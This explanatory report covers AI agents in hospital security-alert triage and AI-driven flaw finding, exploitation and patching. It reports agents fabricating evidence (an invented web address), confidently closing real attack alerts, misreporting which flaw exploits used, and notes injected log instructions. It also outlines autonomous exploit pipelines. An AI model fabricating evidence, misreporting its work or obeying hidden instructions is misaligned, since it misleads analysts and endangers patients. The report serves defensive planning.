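1. The agent gathers context. It looks up the outside address in databases of known malicious addresses and finds nothing. It then checks which device was using the internal address at 2:14, because these addresses change. It was a workstation in radiology.
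2. It queries the logs. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects the hospital's logs in one place, and the agent searches it for everything the workstation did that night.
3. It forms explanations and tests them. The transfer could be a backup or a theft. A backup would probably have run on earlier nights too, while a thief would have had to log in first. The agent finds no earlier transfers, but it does find a remote login at 1:35 by an account that had never used this machine.
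4. It gives a verdict of probable data theft and attaches the search and log entry behind each claim.
5. It proposes disconnecting the workstation. An analyst reads the log entries and approves or refuses.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes similar lookups for the security team of a large university. Its tools are read-only, and a person closes every ticket. The three analysts who used it most took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes from loading a ticket to closing it, including the agent's running time and any interruptions. Even at 7.6 minutes each, approving 1,000 closures a day would take about 127 hours each day. If an analyst takes ten minutes to approve a disconnection, the thief has ten more minutes to copy records.

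### What the controlled tests measured

The two benchmarks in *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) test parts of this work. The first has 609 multiple-choice questions about logs of malware running in an isolated environment. An answer counted only if the model chose all the correct options and no others. Models got 23–34% right, compared with 0.63% for random guessing. On the second, which has 588 questions about published threat reports, they got 43–53% right from images of the pages and did 5 to 10 percentage points better with extracted text. Reasoning at length improved scores less than it does in mathematics or coding. The tests predate GPT-5 and Claude 4. The questions also come with the relevant evidence, which an investigator has to find.

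*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to search for evidence in 57 tables of logs, collected from eight simulated attacks on a fictional company. In each of the 589 test questions, the agent starts from one alert and must find a detail connected with another, such as an account's identifier. It has up to 25 steps to query the database and answer. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong one can earn partial credit for clues found on the way (0.4 for the last clue before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that). Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. GPT-4o scored 0.293. Newer models would probably do better.

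The agents relied on alerts from existing detectors. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues removed the alerts from the database and left only the raw logs, and a GPT-4o agent's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213.

Neither benchmark tests the decision whether to close an alert. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested that decision on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack, 225 of them related to the attack. They compared five common agent designs and then built their own, AIDA. All six designs used GPT-4.1. The table shows AIDA and three of the five common designs.

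| Design | How it decides | Attack alerts missed | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Makes up to three tool calls, then decides | 40.4% | 5,075 |
| Majority vote | Runs three separate investigations | 54.2% | 28,002 |
| Self-verification | Writes and answers questions to check its own decision | 70.2% | 33,438 |
| AIDA | Has a second agent challenge the verdict and a third judge it | 3.1% | 33,942 |

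The simplest of the five designs missed the fewest attacks, so more computation alone did not help. AIDA's challenger receives the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning. In one case, the first agent classified a mail login as an attack because the account had logged in seven times in three minutes. The challenger objected that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge correctly closed the alert. The judge can close an alert only with positive evidence of a harmless cause or after a sufficiently complete search.

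AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, and about 95% of those were real. But 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning. AIDA missed all three alerts about another kind of scanning and one of the two about an intruder gaining administrator rights, which matter more to a hospital. Tsegai and colleagues had also tuned AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. On a subset of 300 alerts, the full system had an F1 score of 0.952, compared with 0.917 for the first agent alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Better evidence gathering may therefore explain more of the improvement than the debate.

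For a hospital that uses open-weight models, results depend heavily on which one it chooses. On the same 300 alerts, AIDA scored 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B, 0.717 with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B and 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B.

Some published results are based on far less evidence. The prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) scored perfectly on six invented alerts, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to 39%.

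### Evidence from working security teams

The best-known field result comes from Microsoft employees studying their company's language-model assistant, Security Copilot. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted the assistant with 88 similar ones that had not, using 95,522 incidents. By the third month, adopters' average time to resolve an incident had fallen by 30.13% relative to the others. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the study found no significant effect in the first two months.

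This was an observational study, so an organisation that bought Copilot may also have hired more analysts. Bono and colleagues acknowledge this. Their main analysis leaves out incidents that took more than 12 hours, and it measures speed but not whether the analysts reached the right conclusion.

Randomised trials deal with the first problem because chance decides who gets the tool. Bono and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people with the assistant finished security-incident tasks 23% faster. They also list gains of about 31% in speed and 35% in accuracy for the trial in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), whose participants were not security analysts. Both trials involved Microsoft researchers and used set tasks. Microsoft claims in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*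 (2024) that 89% of user interactions received positive feedback, but this is weaker evidence because users can like a wrong answer.

A 2025 study by Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one organisation sent to GPT-4 over ten months, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). The largest group of queries, 31%, was about understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% were about writing and editing text. The analysts mostly used the model as a reference and made the decisions themselves.

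The university agent is the closest to an independent deployment in 2026. No seller was involved, though the researchers built the agent and worked in the team. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets of their choice. They kept at least part of its text in 91% of the reports they filed, but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The analysts estimated that the agent saved them roughly 30–50% of their time, but Banstola and colleagues had no measured times for work without it to check this against.

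In *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), Baidu tested an agent on real alerts from a large company's security team. For four types of alert, software repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions and accepted only a version that caught every real threat among 100 past alerts. Baidu then tested each accepted version on 150 later alerts. The agent caught every threat in three types but missed about 19% in the fourth. Judging by its accuracy figures, it closed about a third of the harmless phishing alerts and 98% of the harmless alerts of another type. A hospital should therefore decide separately for each type of alert whether to let an agent close alerts automatically.

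### How the failures show

Invented evidence is hard to spot because it looks like real evidence. In one university ticket, the agent listed a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. When analysts refused to trust text alone, Banstola and colleagues made the software attach a screenshot of each lookup, which the language model cannot alter. Analysts then used the agent much more, although other changes also contributed. The hospital's agent should likewise link every claim to a stored search result, and software should reject any address or file name that does not appear in the stored results.

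An agent also lacks local knowledge. The university agent marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same tunnelling service, which is normal on a network where students run their own devices. A hospital can reduce this problem by giving the agent maintenance schedules and a description of what each device is for.

Agents often confidently close alerts about real attacks after their searches return nothing. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, an agent that chose each search from the previous result closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, but 30.3% when at least one returned a record. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong device or the wrong hour. Asking the same agent to review its decision made the results worse. One design corrected 16 errors and introduced 79, and another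 corrected 25 and introduced 132.

Analysts may stop checking the agent's work. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Most valued language models for repetitive work but rejected them for core decisions, and they feared that over-reliance would lead to missed attacks. At the university, analysts filed the agent's text word for word in 35 of 108 tickets and sent the agent a follow-up message in only 17. In 26 tickets, they deleted a doubt the agent had expressed.

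Banstola and colleagues think the analysts stayed vigilant, since they changed verdicts and caught the invented address. But the analysts had read the agent's report before deciding, so their agreement with it doesn't show that it was right. The hospital could test vigilance by occasionally planting an error in a report on a staged alert and counting how many analysts notice. Very short approval times could also be a sign that analysts aren't checking the reports carefully.

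When responses are automatic, a false alarm can cause an outage. AIDA wrongly escalated about 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If the hospital gets 1,000 alerts a day, nearly all harmless, and automatically disconnects a machine after every escalation, it could take about 12 healthy machines offline each day.

### Hours saved and attacks missed

Suppose the agent closes 900 of the hospital's 1,000 daily alerts and wrongly closes 1 real attack in 50, a lower miss rate than AIDA's. At five minutes per alert, the team saves 75 hours a day. Running AIDA on all 1,000 alerts with GPT-4.1 would cost about $109. The number of missed attacks depends on how many alerts are real attacks, which the hospital doesn't know.

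| Real attack alerts a day | Wrongly closed in a year | Share of closures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 10 | 73 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 50 | 365 | 1 in 900 |

The agent's 73 missed alerts a year don't necessarily mean 73 missed intrusions, as with the detector, and the team may miss more alerts without the agent. If analysts have 25 hours a day, they can check 300 alerts. If they choose these at random and 10 of the 1,000 are real, they leave about 7 real ones unread every day. With the agent, they have only 100 alerts to check, which takes about 8 hours. A team that ranks alerts by severity would do better than random choice, so the fair comparison is between the agent and the hospital's present ranking.

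To estimate the error, analysts can re-check a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the agent's report. If the agent closes N alerts and the analysts find k real attacks among n re-checked ones, then

missed attacks ≈ N × k / n.

Re-checking 50 closed alerts a day takes about four hours and covers 1,500 of the 27,000 alerts closed in a 30-day month. If analysts find one real attack in that sample, they can estimate that the agent missed 18 across all the closed alerts. If they also confirmed 294 real attacks among the alerts the agent escalated, the estimated miss rate is 18 / (18 + 294), or about 6%. However, an estimate based on one discovery is very uncertain, and the 95% interval runs from fewer than 1 missed attack to about 100.

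At the assumed miss rate of 1 in 50, with 10 real alerts a day, the sample would contain no missed attacks in about 7 months out of 10. A sample with no missed attacks would still be consistent with up to 54 of them that month, a miss rate of about 15%. A month of random re-checks therefore can't confirm that an agent rarely misses attacks, though it can reveal one that misses a large share of them.

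The team can make the check more informative by sampling more heavily from closures in which every search came back empty, then scaling up the results for each group separately. In the five designs that Tsegai and colleagues compared, about 18% of such closures were real attacks, though attacks were much more common there than in a hospital. The team can also stage attacks. If the agent misses none of 150 varied ones, its miss rate on similar attacks is probably below 2%. Chen and colleagues propose revising the agent's instructions immediately if a sample contains a missed attack, and having people take over if no revision passes.

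Until the agent passes such tests for a type of alert, the hospital should keep its existing rule that the model ranks alerts and people close them. Low-ranked alerts then stay in the queue, and software can move one up if the same device triggers another alert.

### Rules for automatic response

The approval times below are planning estimates, which the hospital should check in drills.

| Action | Who decides | Time for approval | Limit that software enforces |
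|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs or raise an alert's priority | Agent | None | Read-only tools and checked values |
| Close an alert | Analyst | 5–10 minutes | The alert reopens if related activity appears |
| Disconnect an office computer | Analyst | 2–10 minutes, while any attack continues | At most three at once; reconnection after an hour unless an analyst extends it |
| Disconnect a non-critical server or disable a clinician's account | Analyst and the person responsible for the service | 15 minutes or more | Two separate approvals |
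| Disconnect a critical medical system | Clinical and technical staff together | Depends on the patients affected | The agent's tools cannot do it |

Ransomware can do a lot of damage in ten minutes, especially at night when few analysts are on duty. The hospital may therefore want to automate one response, disconnecting an office computer that suddenly starts rewriting thousands of files. A fixed rule in ordinary software should trigger the disconnection, so that an agent's mistake or an instruction hidden in a log can't cause or prevent it.

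## Finding and fixing software flaws with AI

Disconnecting a machine limits an attack that has already begun, but repairing the flaws that intruders exploit can prevent many attacks. Most of the hospital's software comes from outside companies and volunteer projects, so other people usually find the flaws and write the repairs, called patches. The hospital's main job is to install them in time. AI has made finding flaws much faster for both attackers and defenders, but it has sped up installation less.

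### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

1. **Select code.** Pick the parts of a program that an attacker could reach, such as those that handle messages from outside.
2. **Propose flaws.** Read that code and list possible errors.
3. **Reproduce them.** Run the program on an isolated machine and try to trigger each error.
4. **Judge severity.** Work out what access an attacker would need and what they would gain. Some teams write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw, to prove the danger.
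5. **Write a patch.**
6. **Test it.** Check that the flaw is gone, that related attacks also fail and that the program still works.
7. **Have a person review it.**
8. **Disclose it.** Report the flaw privately to the program's maintainers, who decide whether to accept the patch and when to publish it.
9. **Deploy it.** Every organisation that uses the program installs the new version.

For years, the main automated way to find software flaws was fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes. Language models can also read the code and reason about it. TechRepublic reports that in 2025 Google's agent Big Sleep found a flaw in the database software SQLite that fuzzing had missed and that attackers were already preparing to use.

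AI has made the first three steps cheap. A Microsoft tool took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in Linux, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. Severity ratings and patches are also getting cheaper, but experts still need to check them. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review every flaw that an automated system finds before the company reports it. The speed of review, disclosure and deployment still depends largely on people.

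### DARPA's contest

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether AI systems could find and patch software flaws without human help. For the final, in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. DARPA reported that the seven competing teams' systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs, and wrote 11 patches for such flaws. The average task cost about $152.

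The totals combine all seven systems, so a buyer should expect less from any one of them. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that have survived years of review. The contest showed that automatic patching was possible at a low price, but its scoring could not measure whether maintainers would want the patches.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI ran a much larger search on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how groups of AI agents divided the work. The first group selected the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the total. A second group identified possible flaws within 12 hours, and a third spent 30 hours trying to reproduce them on isolated virtual machines. Other agents then wrote exploits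 for the most promising flaws.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced | 1,724 |
| Working exploits that give full control of the machine | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Of these, patched in the main Linux code when the analysis ended | 61 |
| Patch in preparation | 43 |
| Under report and public discussion | 299 |

The run cost $1,213,430 in model fees, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. That figure appears to leave out the researchers' time. In July OpenAI spent $513,690 on a similar search with an older model and got 166 exploits, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*. That is about $3,095 each. If the two runs are comparable, the cost per exploit fell by almost 60% in three months.

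All 948 flaws allow privilege escalation, which lets someone with a limited account on a machine gain full control of it. The flaws do not by themselves let an outsider in, but an attacker with one stolen password or infected program at the hospital could use them to take control of a whole server.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that its pipeline "generated patches" for 948 flaws. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* gives the impression that all the flaws have been repaired, but a generated patch protects nobody until maintainers accept it and users install it. By the end of the ten-day analysis, the main Linux code had patches for 61 of the flaws, or 6.4%. That figure is not a count of accepted OpenAI patches, because TechRadar lists the 61 as flaws that maintainers had already patched, and other people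 were finding and reporting flaws at the same time. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI had sent out "hundreds" of reports and patches, but doesn't give the number accepted. If the last three groups in the table don't overlap, 545 flaws were in none of them.

These counts come from a few days after the search, and maintainers were working fast, so the share patched has presumably risen since.

An early run also showed why people need to check the results. The agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but reviewers found that 20 of them used an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. A developer who patched the assigned flaw could see such an exploit still work and wrongly conclude that the patch had failed. OpenAI added an independent check that each exploit uses the right flaw, and people still reviewed every exploit, patch and severity rating. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI believes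 the patches can be correct and robust "with human expert-guided iteration".

### What maintainers receive

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected companies and researchers access to a model that is especially good at finding flaws. Bloomberg Opinion reports that participants found more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, but doesn't explain what counted as verified. The number is also hard to compare with public disclosures, which reached 10,740 across the whole software industry in August, or about 43,000 over four months at that rate. Most of the Glasswing flaws were therefore either still private or of a kind that never gets a public entry, such as errors in a company's internal code.

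The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gave a separate set of Anthropic figures in June. The company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and had 23,019 findings, of which it estimated that 6,202 were of high or critical severity. It had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and 97 of those flaws had patches. That is 6%, about the same share as in OpenAI's Linux run. Both figures are early snapshots, but they suggest that the backlog is now in dealing with flaws rather than finding them.

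Maintainers have complained about the quality of security reports as well as their number. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool that a vast number of other programs use. He said that the rate of security reports had doubled in a year, according to the Atlantic Council. Poor AI-written reports led curl to end its bug bounty, which paid people for finding flaws, according to IBM's summary of a podcast. According to the same summary, Stenberg's verdict on Anthropic's Mythos model was measured, but he is far from opposed to AI.

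His project later joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI scheme in which engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check findings before maintainers see them. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open-source vulnerabilities with 'Patch the Planet'* says most of the AI-generated fixes that maintainers receive are useless. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* acknowledges that frontier models produce many false positives. The Trail of Bits engineers reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, reassess its severity and often write the patch in the project's preferred style.

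The quality of a vulnerability report depends heavily on who checked it. A stranger can submit a chatbot's guess in a minute, and a maintainer may need hours to disprove it. But maintainers can't ignore such reports. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploited flaws, finds AI-written advisories painful to interpret but warns that the flaws they describe can be real.

The number of confirmed flaws has also risen. Linux used to fix about 500 numbered vulnerabilities per release and now fixes nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026).

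Models can take over some of the sorting. In July Openwall (2026), a site for security specialists, published a review of Linux vulnerabilities carried out by a series of Claude models. Each flaw went through increasingly intensive levels of analysis, stopping at the first level that was enough. The review classed two flaws as real and reachable on default systems but left them off its most serious list because neither seemed to allow full control. The hospital could use the same method to decide which advisories apply to its machines. Wrongly dismissing an advisory would leave a server open to attack, so the model should be able to move a patch up the list but not remove it.

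### Why a patch gives away its flaw

A patch has to change the faulty code, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see where the fault was. If the only difference is a new line that rejects names longer than 255 characters, the old version evidently mishandled longer names. An attacker still has to work out how to reach that code from outside and what the error would let them do, which used to be slow work for a specialist.

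Security specialists call a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about a zero-day, and one that already has a patch an n-day. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains why language models are suited to exploiting n-days. The model mostly has to read two versions of the code and the maker's notes on what changed, whereas finding a zero-day means searching a whole program. In June the Atlantic Council reported that an Anthropic model had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

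Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) describes a criminal system that finds and exploits software flaws unaided. Google found it on a server that its operator had left open to the internet and named it exploit_agent. The system continuously compared versions of popular web software from before and after each patch announcement, wrote attacks and launched them at sites, without a person approving the steps. The server also held data stolen from victims, so some intrusions had succeeded, though this doesn't show that the system carried them out alone. ENTER.CO's *Ataques con agentes de IA* cautions that one such case doesn't mean all attacks are now autonomous or that any chatbot could do the same.

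The patch window is the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in a print-management system that Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) identifies as PaperCut. Security researchers used AI to build working attacks within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after disclosure, an attacker was attacking hundreds of organisations, probably with AI's help.

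Many organisations usually take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws, according to Bloomberg Opinion. If the hospital had 400 affected servers and updated them at an even rate over 30 days, about 347 would still lack the update after four days.

Details of a flaw sometimes become public before the patch is out. In October the maintainers of PHP, a language behind much of the web, gave 18 hours' notice of a patch for two serious flaws, so that organisations could prepare. Someone accidentally released a video demonstrating the attack, and a security company then published its version of the fix six hours early, according to a second article in Hindustan Times. Governments had advised organisations to take affected systems offline until the patch arrived. Once it did, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, probably written by language models. They did not work, but security teams had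 to test them to find out, and most of that effort was wasted.

After helping to coordinate the response to the PHP flaws, OpenAI proposed a five-stage plan, described in Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). Maintainers and researchers first build the patch and use AI models to look for ways around it. They then tell a few organisations that need time to protect others, such as hosting companies, and later tell governments and a wider circle of operators. Everyone else gets guidance after the patch ships.

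Each additional recipient of early notice could leak the flaw. If 50 organisations know about a flaw and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to balance this risk against the benefit of early notice. The hospital is unlikely to be among the first to hear, so it should plan to learn about most flaws at the same time as attackers.

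A patch can also draw attention to similar errors nearby. After researchers disclosed a Linux flaw called Copy Fail in April, others found the related Dirty Frag. Techzine reports that a further variant, Fragnesia, followed just after organisations had dealt with the earlier ones. A team that installs one patch should therefore expect to update the same component again within weeks.

### Do defenders or attackers gain more?

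Monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures in The Indian Express, and those that Google classed as high-risk rose from 131 to more than 350. People can fix a flaw once it is disclosed, and many of these had existed for years. Anthropic reports that one of its models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

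Only about 0.2% of the disclosed flaws had been exploited, according to the Google data that Bloomberg Opinion cites. Zero-days grew slowly for most of the year, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, although there were 22 in August. The editorial concludes that defenders have at least a temporary advantage.

The 0.2% may understate the risk, because it counts only exploitation that someone has noticed, and flaws disclosed last month have had little time to attract attackers. Even if the percentage stays the same, the number of exploited flaws would rise with disclosures, from about 10 a month at January's volume to 21 at August's.

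Bloomberg Opinion also cites an unnamed study in which companies fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities known to be exploited. Of 10,000 newly disclosed flaws, about 20 will be exploited, and a company that uses all the affected software and matches the 26% figure will fully fix five of them. The other 15 matter far more than the thousands that nobody attacks. A hospital could install thousands of patches and still be exposed to the attacks that are happening.

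The argument that AI favours defenders is based on their access to code and models and on the lasting value of repairs. Developers have the source code and can search it before release, and AI companies have given defenders early use of their strongest models. Once maintainers fix a flaw, everyone who updates is rid of it, and exploits for it lose value as more people update. If developers can find flaws faster than new code introduces them, the number remaining should eventually fall.

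Attackers have the advantage in the last step, installing updates, because they need only one unpatched machine, while the hospital has to update all of them without interrupting care. Some machines never get a patch. Hindustan Times, citing the refrigeration-controller maker Danfoss, reports that the systems that failed when cyberattacks hit French supermarkets in October were mostly old ones that no longer received updates. Old scanners and infusion pumps may be in the same position. The defenders' exclusive access is also unlikely to last. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, recently helped to uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects. In the attacks that the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) examined, criminals most often used cheap Chinese models with a free hacking kit called ARTEX.

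Attackers' tools still have obvious weaknesses: they produce a lot of traffic that investigators can spot, and the models sometimes invent details or even targets. But some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to administrator-level control in under three hours, which leaves defenders little time to respond. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

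Anthropic expects that attackers may gain in the short term and defenders in the long term, with a turbulent period in between. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* argues that defenders have a head start but must use it quickly. Both companies sell the models they are writing about, and Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* goes straight from its warning to Google's defence products. These commercial interests don't make the forecasts wrong, but nobody has yet measured the balance between attackers and defenders directly, for instance by tracking the number of successful intrusions through known flaws.

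Distinguishing between types of defenders resolves part of the disagreement. A large software company can find a flaw in its own service, fix it and deploy the fix the same day, so it probably benefits from AI already. A hospital receives more patches than before and has less time to install each one. For the next year or two, AI is more likely to harm the hospital than help it unless the hospital installs patches faster. In the long run, the hospital should benefit from better software, but only on equipment that still gets updates.

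### A patching order for the hospital

The team can't install every patch at once, so it should start with the flaws attackers are using. CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities lists flaws that have a clear remedy and reliable evidence of exploitation. It doesn't show which of the hospital's machines are affected, so the team also needs the component lists described earlier, matched automatically against new advisories. The team should also keep a short list of the flaws it is watching. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* is a good model, with separate columns for whether exploit code is public, whether anyone is using it and whether a patch exists.

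Systems that anyone on the internet can reach need an urgent patch whenever a flaw would let an outsider in without a password. Waiting for a catalogue entry would be too slow, because the evidence may arrive only after mass attacks have started.

The 12-hour limit in the table below comes from India's national cyber-security agency, which asks for it "where feasible". The other limits are proposals that the hospital should adjust after a drill.

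| Order | What to patch | Time limit | If the team can't patch in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flaws already under attack, on systems that face the internet | 12 hours | Block access from the internet or switch the system off |
| 2 | Other flaws that let an outsider in without a password, on the same systems | 24 hours | As above |
| 3 | Flaws under attack on internal systems, starting with those that control others: user accounts, backups, software updates | 3 days | Allow connections only from administrators' machines |
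| 4 | Privilege-escalation flaws on shared servers, including those that run the language model or open untrusted files | 7 days, or 2 if exploit code is public | Remove unneeded accounts and move risky programs to separate virtual machines |
| 5 | Office computers and browsers | Automatic, with a small test group a few hours ahead of the rest | Disconnect computers that miss two updates |
| 6 | Everything else | Monthly | Record the reason and a new date |

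Medical devices need their own patching schedule, because a faulty update could harm a patient and the manufacturer may have to approve the update first. If a serious flaw affects a device, the team should restrict its network connections the same day and install the patch once clinical and technical staff agree. A device that no longer gets patches should stay restricted permanently, and the hospital should budget to replace it.

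Fast patching conflicts with the earlier advice to wait a few days before installing new package releases, in case an attacker has hijacked one. The team can keep the delay for routine releases and waive it when the maintainers publish a security advisory naming the fixed version. The team should still check the update's signature and hash, and install it on one machine before the others.

Someone also needs the authority to switch off a public system at night, because the PHP warning gave organisations only hours to act. The hospital should decide beforehand which services it can do without for a day, such as online appointment booking, and how staff will manage in the meantime.
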